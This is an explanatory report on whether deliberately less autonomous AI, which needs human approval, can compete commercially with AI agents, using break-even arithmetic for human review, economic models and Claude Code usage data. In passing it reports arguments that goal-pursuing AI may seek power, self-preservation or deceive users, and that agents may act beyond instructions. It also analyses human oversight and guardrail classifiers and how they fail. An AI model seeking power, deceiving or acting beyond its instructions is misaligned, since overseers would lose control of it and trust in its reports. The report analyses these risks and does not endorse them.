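# Can Deliberately Less Autonomous AI Survive Commercially Against AI Agents?

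## What counts as less autonomous AI, and what counts as commercial survival

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as running code or buying things, without a person approving each one. Restricted-autonomy AI is AI whose maker or operator deliberately limits what it can do without a person, even where more autonomy is technically possible. Some researchers and policy writers favour it because they consider it safer. But buyers often gain from AI that acts, and a product that too few people buy may disappear whatever its benefits to society. Whether restricted-autonomy AI can survive commercially alongside agents depends partly on definitions, since both autonomy and commercial survival come in degrees.

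### Autonomy as a scale

Three AI systems might handle a supplier's invoice differently. The first compares the invoice with the purchase order and notifies a clerk that the amounts match; the clerk then makes the payment. The second prepares the payment and sends it once the clerk clicks "approve". The third pays the supplier on its own, and the clerk learns of it from the monthly statement. All three may run on the same underlying model. There are also intermediate designs. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces the OECD's classification, which includes a system that goes ahead unless a person stops it.

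Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which Lassiter and Bent also summarise. Each level is named after the role left to the user.

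| Level and user's role | How user and system divide the work | The invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the system helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after approval | The clerk asks the system to find the matching purchase order |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time | The system checks routine lines while the clerk rings the supplier about a disputed one |
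| 3. Consultant | The system leads and asks for expertise or preferences; the user may have no direct way to take over | The system plans the month's payments and asks which suppliers to pay early |
| 4. Approver | The system turns to the user only for obstacles, missing credentials or consequential actions | The system pays small invoices and asks for a signature on large ones |
| 5. Observer | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch | The system pays everything |

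The word "approver" is easy to misread, because a level 4 system settles most matters alone. Human approval is a rule that a person must accept an AI's proposed action before it takes effect, and it can cover every payment or only a handful. A system that asks before every payment belongs near the bottom of the scale. Two sellers could therefore both advertise human approval and offer very different products. AI at a low level counts as restricted-autonomy AI only if its maker or operator could have allowed it more autonomy and chose not to, which excludes a chatbot too weak to handle a payment.

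Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. To illustrate this, they describe one imaginary agent at all five levels of autonomy, changing only the user's role and keeping the model, software tools and user's request the same. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions a system can take. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy, while one that keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy even if it has many tools.

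Generality, the breadth of tasks a system can handle, is also a separate property. The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives examples in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay on AI policy. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but narrow, a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and the Go program AlphaGo is extremely capable at one game. A system could therefore outperform every accountant in the company and still have no power to pay a bill. This matters to sellers because they can restrict a model's autonomy without necessarily making the model worse.

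### Where the restriction sits

A maker can restrict an AI's autonomy in training, in the product, or through permissions that a user can change. These restrictions differ mainly in how easily someone can reverse them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting autonomy through training. Its Scientist AI would learn to estimate how probable statements are and would have no goals of its own. A buyer could not make it run an accounts department by changing a setting. Agency could still emerge unintentionally, so part of the plan is to prevent that, for instance by fixing a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world.

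A seller can restrict a product without changing the model by withholding the tools it would need to act. The invoice adviser has no bank credentials or payment button, though the model behind it might use both competently. An ordinary customer cannot easily add them while the seller runs the model on its own servers, but an engineer with access to the output can write software that carries out the advice. The seller can also remove the restriction by releasing a version with a payment button once its rivals do.

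Permissions are the easiest limit to undo. In Feng and colleagues' level 4 example, the user specifies beforehand which actions require approval, and whoever writes that list can shorten it. A clerk tired of approving requests might raise the approval threshold from $500 to $50,000 in seconds, unless the employer has locked the setting.

Limits set in training are the hardest for a buyer to reverse, except when the developer releases the model for general use and modification. Aguirre warns that outsiders can probably strip any built-in safety measures from a powerful model released this way. Whether a limit lasts therefore depends on who holds the model as well as on how the developer trained it.

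Bengio and colleagues mention other limits, which are confining a system's knowledge to one field, narrowing the range of actions it can take, or restricting how far ahead it can plan. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do but don't require a person to oversee it, so a product may have all of them and still be an AI agent.

### From tool AI to non-agentic AI

The older name for AI that only supplies information or options is tool AI. The idea took shape in 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell discussed the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent machines, with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky asked why, if a computer could calculate the outcome of each possible action, it shouldn't be designed to report the results instead of acting on them. He compared such a system to Google Maps, which proposes a route but does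 not drive the car (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Among other objections, Tallinn expected groups with competing systems to come under enormous strategic pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for the next human instruction. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but did not think it very relevant.

The following year, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained the distinction using two steps. Tools and agents both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the result, along with alternatives and likely consequences, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can separate these steps in most or all modern software, so tool AI should be the default picture of how advanced AI would work. The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents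 would be more intelligent and more valuable to their users.

By 2025 companies were selling agents, including OpenAI's Operator and Cognition's Devin, and tool AI returned as a proposal to change course. Bengio and colleagues published their non-agentic design in February. In March, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) called for closing off artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and building tool AI instead. In a September podcast episode, *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), Erkers discussed a Foresight Institute project that treats tool AI as one of two alternatives to the race to AGI. More recently, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposed reforms of government and business that would prioritize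 tool-like systems over agentic ones. Unlike Karnofsky, who had expected tool AI to arrive by default, these newer advocates assume that somebody will have to bring it about.

### Grades of commercial survival

Restricted-autonomy AI could survive at any of three levels. At the highest, ordinary buyers in the mass market choose it for ordinary tasks about as often as they choose an agent, at prices that cover its costs. At the middle level, it covers its costs only in a niche. An invoice adviser, for example, might survive on sales to a few hundred firms with unusual reasons to keep a person in charge of payments, while everyone else buys the agent. At the lowest level, it survives only with public support, such as a subsidy, a guaranteed purchase or a rule that restricts its rivals. A niche product may also receive such support, but its buyers would still cover its costs if the support ended.

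To count as commercial survival, a product must keep its restriction as well as stay on the market. If a seller ships its invoice system with approval switched on and most customers switch it off, the seller may prosper, but it is now selling an agent. A non-profit's budget is also poor evidence of commercial survival. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes the organisation he founded to develop Scientist AI as a non-profit that puts safety above commercial imperatives, and donors could fund such an organisation for years without any sales.

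The value of a given grade depends on the harm in question. An adviser in a niche can protect its own customers from mistaken payments, but it does nothing about the agents that everyone else runs. If the danger is the irreversible loss of human control that worries Bengio and colleagues, the niche's customers are exposed to it too. A guardrail, which is a system that judges an AI agent's proposed action and can block it, would be an exception because its customers are the people who run agents.

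### External harm and unobservable safety

Buyers have good reason to pay for safety that protects them. If the invoice agent sends $40,000 to a fraudster, the company loses that money and will look for a more careful product. If the agent leaks the supplier's bank details, much of the loss falls on the supplier. The supplier's loss is an external harm, which is harm from a system that falls on people other than its buyer and seller and so is missing from the price.

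Suppose human approval adds $2 of clerk's time to each invoice, and prevents on average $1.50 of losses to the company and $1 of losses to everyone else. Approval is worth $2.50 to society, but only $1.50 to the company, so the company buys the agent. It would do so even if it were careful and fully informed about its own risk. The gap between the company's interest and society's widens with the share of the harm that falls on outsiders, and nearly all of the harm does in the catastrophes that advocates of non-agentic AI describe. Sellers face pressures too. Bengio describes competition between companies and between countries as an incentive to accelerate without sufficient caution, and O'Neill and colleagues likewise regard competition, profit and speed as not aligned with safety.

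Even when the harm falls on the buyer, the buyer often cannot see how safe a product is. If one system has a 1 in 100 chance of a disastrous error each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the first will get through its first year without disaster 99% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time. A year without disaster is therefore almost no evidence of which system the buyer has. A buyer who cannot tell the products apart will not pay the full premium for the safer one, and its maker may be unable to recover the cost of making it safer.

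Third-party certification could help. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Checking an agent's level is laborious. Capability tests do not measure autonomy, and reading the code does not show how the agent behaves with a user. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on its tasks with no help, then with gradually more, until it reaches a required score. The least help it needs to do so indicates its level. Placing an agent at level 1 could take five rounds, and a new tool or working environment would void the certificate. The certificate would also be an imperfect guide to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something risky after one easy click of approval may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

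### Whether less autonomy means more safety

The case for restricted-autonomy AI rests on the premise that it is safer, which its advocates have to argue for. Karnofsky reasoned that a program that only calculates and displays has no goal to advance by deceiving its user. Bengio and colleagues add that systems built to pursue goals may seek power or their own preservation as a means to almost any end, and that a system that only explains and predicts lacks that motive. Neither argument covers misuse. Karnofsky told Tallinn that a sufficiently good adviser would be dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. Aguirre claims only that a tool is not inherently unsafe, likening it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

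The main doubt is whether people will check the system's advice. If they follow it without checking, the company pays for their time and still gets most of the system's mistakes. Branwen predicted that users would check a tool AI's answers less as they trusted it more, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4.

The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how large the effect could be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the researchers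 simulated the AI and planted its errors, the results measure deference to supposed AI advice and cannot be used to estimate what happens in a clinic.

A trial with working doctors suggests the opposite. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes showed no significant difference in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is decent evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but weaker evidence about what they would do if an assessment were wrong.

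The stakes for the person checking may partly explain the difference. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), mere access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment. Paying participants for accuracy partly reversed this, and they relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. A clerk who has to answer for mistaken payments may therefore check invoices more carefully than one who does not, although paying for accuracy did not remove the problem in the experiments.

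## How a buyer weighs an AI that advises against one that acts

The invoice adviser takes up a clerk's time on every payment. The invoice agent saves that time but lets through mistakes that a clerk might have caught. If the two products run on the same model and sell at the same price, the adviser is the better buy only when the mistakes a clerk catches would have cost the company more than the clerk's time.

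### The break-even condition

The sum needs five quantities:

- p, the AI's error rate
- L, the loss from an error that nobody catches, counting everyone whom it hurts
- λ, the share of that loss that the buyer bears
- d, the share of errors that human review catches
- h, the review cost, which is the human time and delay needed to check an output and carry it out

Without review, the buyer can expect to lose p·λ·L on each action. With review, the buyer pays h and still loses (1 − d)·p·λ·L to the errors that slip past. Review therefore pays when

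h < d·p·λ·L

and the break-even condition is the point at which the two sides are equal.

In a hypothetical case, review costs $10 per action, reviewers catch 60% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $1,000, all of which the buyer bears. At an error rate of 5%, review saves 0.6 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $30 per action, three times its cost. At 1% it saves only $6, so the buyer does better to let the agent act alone. Review breaks even at an error rate of $10 ÷ (0.6 × $1,000), or about 1.67%.

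So an adviser can lose customers when its underlying model improves. If the error rate drops from 5% to 1%, review stops being worth paying for. But at a loss of $10,000 per error, the break-even rate falls to about 0.17%, so a buyer who gives agents bigger jobs as they improve may continue to find review worth paying for.

The catch rate may be the least certain number in the calculation. If a clerk caught only a fifth of an agent's errors, roughly as the inexperienced readers in the mammogram study did, the break-even rate would rise to 5%, and review that had seemed clearly worthwhile would barely cover its cost. Buyers can improve review by making outputs easier to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research on overreliance in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. It also points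 out that review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more. A firm that adds agents without adding reviewers should therefore expect h to rise.

Catching an error also saves a little less than the whole loss, because somebody has to redo the task and may get it wrong too. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes both the cost of redoing the task and the chance of failure in a fuller version of the same condition. If redoing an action costs $50 and succeeds nine times in ten, each caught error in the hypothetical case saves $850 instead of $1,000, and the break-even rate rises from 1.67% to 1.96%.

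The buyer can also leave AI out of the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool's value depends on how the cost of checking an output compares with the cost of producing it. Extracting fields from a document takes much longer than checking them, so a tool saves money even if a person reviews everything. In work that relies heavily on judgement, checking costs nearly as much as deciding. If a lawyer needs $300 of time to form an opinion and $280 to check the AI's, the adviser saves at most $20, before subtracting its price. An adviser therefore loses to the agent where errors are rare or inexpensive, and to the unaided professional where checking is slow.

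### Checking some actions and not others

The simple calculation treats every action alike, so a buyer reviews either everything or nothing. Suppose instead that 10 invoices in a batch of 100 come from new suppliers and have an 8% error rate, while the other 90 have a 0.2% error rate. Reviewing all 100 costs $1,000 and saves $588. Reviewing only the 10 risky ones costs $100 and saves $480, which is better than reviewing all of them or none.

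*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also arrives at partial review, but with a different model. In this model, an unreviewed mistake feeds into later actions that nobody reviews either, so the harm per unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed. When the initial harm from an unreviewed action is roughly a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions to the agent. When the initial harm is four-fifths of the review cost, the cheapest policy leaves only 8% to the agent, and when it exceeds the review cost, it leaves none. The model is conceptual and was not estimated from data, so the percentages depend on the paper's assumption about how fast errors spread.

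Partial review is a problem for anyone selling restricted-autonomy AI, because a product that requires approval for every payment has to compete with an agent that requests it only for doubtful ones, as in Feng and colleagues' level 4 design. That agent's performance depends on whether it can identify the doubtful payments. *The Checking Problem* advises buyers to ask vendors whether a system can detect its own errors, and notes that every pilot reports accuracy but almost none reports this. If an agent is as confident about its bad payments as about its good ones, selective approval will miss the bad ones, which makes full review somewhat more attractive.

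### Losses that fall on someone else

So far the buyer has borne the whole loss. The table keeps the other figures from the hypothetical case and lowers the buyer's share.

| Buyer's share of the loss (λ) | What review saves the buyer at a 5% error rate | Error rate above which the buyer pays for review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 1.67% |
| 0.5 | $15 | 3.33% |
| 0.33 | $10 | 5% |
| 0.2 | $6 | 8.33% |
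| 0.05 | $1.50 | 33.3% |

Some of the remaining loss may fall on the seller, who will build it into the price. The rest is external harm. For society as a whole, review is worthwhile when h is less than d·p·L. This condition doesn't depend on λ, so the threshold error rate is 1.67% in every row. A buyer who bears a fifth of the loss will therefore skip review at error rates between 1.67% and 8.33%, even though review would be worth its cost to society. Below 1.67%, review isn't worth its cost to either the buyer or society, so the agent should act alone.

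An agent might have a 1 in 10 million chance per action of causing $1 trillion of damage, while the company running it has only $10 million to lose. If review caught 60% of such errors, it would be worth $60,000 per action to society but 60 cents to the company. Reviewers may not recognise the dangerous action, though, and if they almost never do, review is worth little to anybody.

A similar split exists inside firms, where the employee who decides how carefully to check is rarely the one who bears the loss. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a worker gains 8 units from a successful task and loses 6 from a failed one, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The difference between success and failure is therefore worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. The worker also bears the full effort of checking, while the employer counts only 30% of it. A rational worker will then check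 less than the employer would like, even without being lazy or placing too much trust in the AI.

A slight difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can turn careful checking into no checking. This is because expected value in their model rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks the worker hands to the AI, so the best share is almost always all or none. A better AI can leave the employer worse off, because some workers then stop checking its work. This gives firms a selfish reason to buy restricted-autonomy AI, because an employer who bears the whole loss may want an approval step that its staff cannot switch off.

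### What each support would change

Regulation, procurement, public funding and liability would each affect a different part of the condition. At a 5% error rate, a buyer who bears a fifth of the loss would spend $10 on review to save itself $6, although the total saving for everyone would be $30.

| Support | What it changes | What would tip this buyer towards review |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Removes the unreviewed option or makes it dearer | A ban, or a charge of more than $4 on each unreviewed action |
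| Procurement | Brings in a buyer with a higher λ | A public agency that counts all the harm and so values review at $30 |
| Public funding | Lowers h or raises d | A subsidy of more than $4 per review, or research that cuts its cost below $6 |
| Liability | Raises λ | A rule that makes the buyer bear more than a third of the loss |

Better reviewers alone would not be enough in this case. Even if they caught every error, review would save the buyer $10 and only break even. At an error rate of 1%, review saves society $6 and costs $10, so any support that led buyers to use it would waste $4 per action, unless the loss from an error were larger than people thought.

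### People as the slow step

The buyer's calculation treats h as fixed. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that the human step matters more as the AI improves. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which removing a step that takes a fraction f of the total time multiplies speed by 1 ÷ (1 − f). Removing a step that takes 10% of the time therefore raises output by at most 11% (the essay gives 10%, which is the saving in time). A human who accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions limits it to half the speed it could reach alone.

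The gain from removing the person grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI needs nine minutes to prepare a contract summary and a person needs one minute to approve it. Removing the person raises output by 11%. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the person's minute takes up 53% of the total, and removing it more than doubles the speed. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, removing the person makes the process about twelve times faster. Keeping the person in the process then means many times more lost output than before, even though the person is no slower.

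The Amdahl arithmetic is decisive for a buyer that needs each decision at once, but much weaker for one that can wait. A high-frequency trading firm cannot wait, and Branwen reasons that no profitable firm of that sort could keep many people in the process. A company paying invoices on 30-day terms loses nothing if each one waits an afternoon for a signature, since the AI can prepare the next hundred in the meantime. The company is limited by its clerk's total hours, and can ease that limit by hiring or by reviewing fewer invoices.

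Chess gives a different reason to remove the person, who can introduce mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

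To include this in the break-even condition, let e be the share of correct outputs that a reviewer spoils. Review then saves (d·p − e·(1 − p))·λ·L. With e at 1% and the other figures as before, review saves $20.50 per action at a 5% error rate but loses $3.90 at a 1% error rate, before counting the reviewer's pay. As the AI's own errors become rare, the harm from errors that reviewers add can exceed the savings from those they catch. The essay lists regulation and fear of very bad outcomes among the things that might slow the adoption of agents anyway, but predicts that buyers will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse.

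### Whether acting makes an AI more intelligent

Branwen also argues that agents will give better answers as well as faster ones, because an AI that can choose its actions can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a program must find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct answer to a question switches from no to yes. It needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to locate the point to within 0.001, but only about ten if it can choose each one, because each well-chosen example halves the remaining range. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* finds similar gains throughout machine learning, in programs that choose which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing or which settings to train with. AlphaGo reached professional strength by imitating human games, then exceeded human strength by playing against itself.

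Most of that activity stays inside the developer's laboratory. AlphaGo's practice games put no customer's money at risk, and its makers could have sold the finished program purely as an adviser to Go players. A seller can likewise let a model learn by acting in simulations and then release it without the ability to make payments. The argument therefore has little force against products that a seller restricts after training, but more against Scientist AI, where the restriction is part of the training.

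Live use may still give agents an advantage. An agent that pays invoices gets data on which payments bounced, while an adviser gets it only if somebody reports back. According to a 2019 talk that Branwen quotes, when YouTube moved from predicting the next video to a system trained on the effects of its own recommendations, a lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

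The essay also gives what it calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can behave as a tool by only communicating, so it performs as well as the tool when acting is unhelpful and can do better when acting helps. The proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses.

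Even under those conditions, the result covers only the best performance an agent could achieve and leaves out safety and trust. An invoice agent told only to advise still holds the company's bank credentials. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance per invoice that it sends a mistaken $50,000 payment anyway, the company loses an average of $5 per invoice. An adviser without credentials can't make that payment, so the buyer avoids the loss without having to trust assurances that the AI will follow its instructions.

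A buyer can set an agent with an approval setting to act only after approval. At equal prices, that agent is at least as good as an AI that can only advise, for a buyer who trusts the setting. Sellers of restricted-autonomy AI therefore have to sell the restriction itself, to buyers who need to show a customer or an auditor that the system cannot act, or who want to prevent their own staff from letting it act.

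The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Branwen that tools and agents will specialise more than they compete. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but argues that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict static data. He describes GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, as a predictor that took 99.9% of the computation, plus a light adapter that made it a usable chatbot. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so that figure does not describe current models well.

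Barak also concedes the economic argument in his reply, since he does not claim that tools alone could deliver the same benefits. If he is right about where the intelligence comes from, an adviser and an agent can share most of their development cost. A company that already has the large model could then produce an adviser cheaply, but a rival could add the part that acts just as cheaply.

### When checking costs more than the work

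Branwen sees people as a delay, whereas Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the time of people able to check AI as the scarcest input in the economy. They assign every task a cost of automating it, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, and a cost of verifying it. The verification cost is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the outcome to become known, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to turn out badly. An experienced investor can judge sooner but costs more. If experienced investors' pay rises faster than their speed, having the best people check becomes more expensive.

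A firm automates a task when that costs less than a worker's wage, and verifies the result when it can afford to. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from right to left. Some tasks may even move from left to right, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and a firm that automates their jobs stops producing the experts it will later need to check work. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop.

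In the runaway risk zone, a firm can leave a cheap agent unused or run it unchecked. If most of the harm would fall on others, running it unchecked is the profitable choice, and a firm that holds back will face competitors that run theirs unchecked. In the model, a firm spends more on verification when it is more exposed to liability or runs more agents, and its spending drops to the minimum as liability approaches zero, which is the case of a very small λ.

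Under the break-even condition, a buyer stops checking the AI's work either when p falls so far that there are few errors left to catch, or when h rises so far that checking isn't worthwhile even though many errors remain. Sales of unsupervised agents would not show which had happened. Catalini and colleagues are worried about the second case, in which buyers stop checking while errors are still common.

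They derive this result from assumptions about costs, and it depends heavily on verification continuing to require human time. They reject the obvious alternative, having one AI check another, as a source of false confidence, arguing that similar models share blind spots. But they assume a large penalty for shared errors without measuring one, and such a check could still be worth buying. At a 1% error rate in the hypothetical case, where human review loses money, an automated check that cost 10 cents and caught only a fifth of errors would save $2 per action. Buyers who give up on human approval may therefore try guardrails before going without checks altogether. They would still be exposed to any errors the guardrail and the agent share.

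Chatbots and image generators sold so well early on partly because people could check the output in seconds. That success is weak evidence that buyers will keep checking when an agent's work takes days to produce and longer to assess.

### What advice-only AI costs in output

A single buyer's choice also affects wages and prices elsewhere, which the break-even condition holds fixed. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model what happens when everybody's AI can only advise. People in the model differ in how much they know. Each takes on work, meets a problem of random difficulty and succeeds if they know enough to solve it. Someone who is stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, which takes up that person's time. Firms therefore sort people into workers, who handle routine problems, and solvers, who handle the problems workers can't. Firms can also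 turn computing power into AI agents, all equally knowledgeable. In one version of the model, these agents can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can do, while in the other they can only help a person who is stuck.

Total output is always higher in the version with autonomous AI, but the two versions benefit different people. The least knowledgeable do best under advice-only AI, which solves problems for them without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable prefer autonomous AI because it can do routine work and leave them the hard problems. The benefit to the least knowledgeable fits several studies of AI assistants. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an assistant in a large company's customer support centre greatly improved the productivity of less skilled staff but barely affected that of experienced staff.

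Sellers should be concerned that, in Ide and Talamàs's model, computing power rents for zero when AI can only advise. They assume that computing power is abundant relative to human time, and an adviser is useful only while a person is asking it something. Suppose there is enough computing power for a million advisers, but people can keep only 200,000 of them busy. The owners of the idle 800,000 would accept any price above zero, so they bid the price down to zero. But an autonomous AI can always produce something by itself, so no owner would rent it out for less than it could earn that way.

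Advice-only AI would then be plentiful and useful but almost impossible to profit from, and its users would get the benefit. An adviser that knows too little would find no users even if it were free, because workers in the economic model can take each problem to only one helper, so asking the AI means giving up the chance to ask a colleague.

Real sellers have some protection from this. The zero price is for computing power in a market where every firm has access to the same AI, and a company with a better model or exclusive data could charge for that advantage. Ide and Talamàs note that their results also hold when computing power has a small positive price, and hold with qualifications when it is much scarcer. The result matters for margins because sellers of advice compete for a limited amount of human attention, while sellers of agents can expand into work that nobody is watching.

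RAND, a research organisation, gives a much larger estimate of the output at stake. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain quantities at random 1,000 times. It compares two extremes, Tool World, where AI only assists people, and Agent World, where AI can replace them and copy itself.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean size in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
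|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy ended up 3.55 times the size of Tool World's on average, but a few simulations with explosive growth pulled that average up. An economy that grew at the median 4.6% for twenty years would finish about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at 2.0%. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of simulations, usually because agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

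The assumptions produce much of this gap, which Sytsma calls unsurprising. In Tool World, AI does no work of its own, so the size of the human population limits output. Tools directly help only researchers, who start at 0.5% of the population, and everyone else benefits only through new technology. A tool that let a clerk process twice as many invoices would add nothing directly. Each agent does the work of at least one person, and up to ten in production or twenty in research, and can substitute perfectly for human labour. Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved the problems of safety and control, and that the economy adjusts without friction.

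The gain from tools depends heavily on the simulations' assumptions. If tools made every worker 20% more productive by 2045, output would be about 13% higher, given the 65% share of output that Sytsma attributes to labour. That would add roughly 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, three times the entire gain from tools in the simulations, but Agent World would still be well ahead. The direction of the result is believable, since only machines that can work alone add to the workforce. The size of the gap is closer to an upper bound, which is how Sytsma presents it.

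Most of the growth advantage also appeared in economies where agents made up more than 90% of researchers. Where they made up less than a quarter, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. A cautious firm that adds a few agents to its research department would therefore see little of that advantage.

Sytsma also estimates how large the unmodelled benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. For the period to 2045, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP, with the lowest figure for the most risk-averse planner. Sytsma considers this a fairly modest threshold compared with the possibility of human extinction. A government could reasonably accept that trade, but a company choosing invoice software would give up its own share of the output and receive almost none of the safety benefit.

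## How much autonomy users and firms choose today

The best evidence of how much autonomy buyers choose comes from programmers, because they adopted agents early and their tools record each approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve every action, such as editing a file or running a command, but many users turned these requests off. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped making human approval the default on most plans.

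### What Claude Code's users did

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on two sets of records. The first came from Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions. The second was a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models, where the company could see each action but not the sequence it belonged to. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data, so Anthropic's model Claude classified it.

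Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent take every action without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user steps in. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

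That is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with users stopping fewer bad actions. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, and so rarely needs to interrupt. Once the agent no longer asks for approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it, and four extra interruptions per 100 turns may not replace all the earlier refusals. The most common reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

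The figures also don't prove that experience makes people want more autonomy. Everyone in the auto-approval data had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have wanted more autonomy from the start, and people who distrusted it had probably quit long before reaching 750.

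Most turns were still short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a deployment overhang. The Decoder points out that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI promote a similar idea. All three companies sell AI, so they have an interest in persuading customers to delegate more.

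A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions by agents that customers had built, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, human approval lasts longest on small tasks, where mistakes usually do the least harm.

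Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. So the people best able to check the agent's work let it do the most between checks. The study probably understates how much people delegate, because it left out sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of activity.

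In an invoice system built on this pattern, the company would decide which suppliers to pay early, and the system would make the payments. Claude Code's users seem content with that division of labour, and it leaves little room for a product that sends every payment back to a clerk.

### The change of default

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode". A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In this report's terms, Anthropic replaced human approval with a guardrail. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

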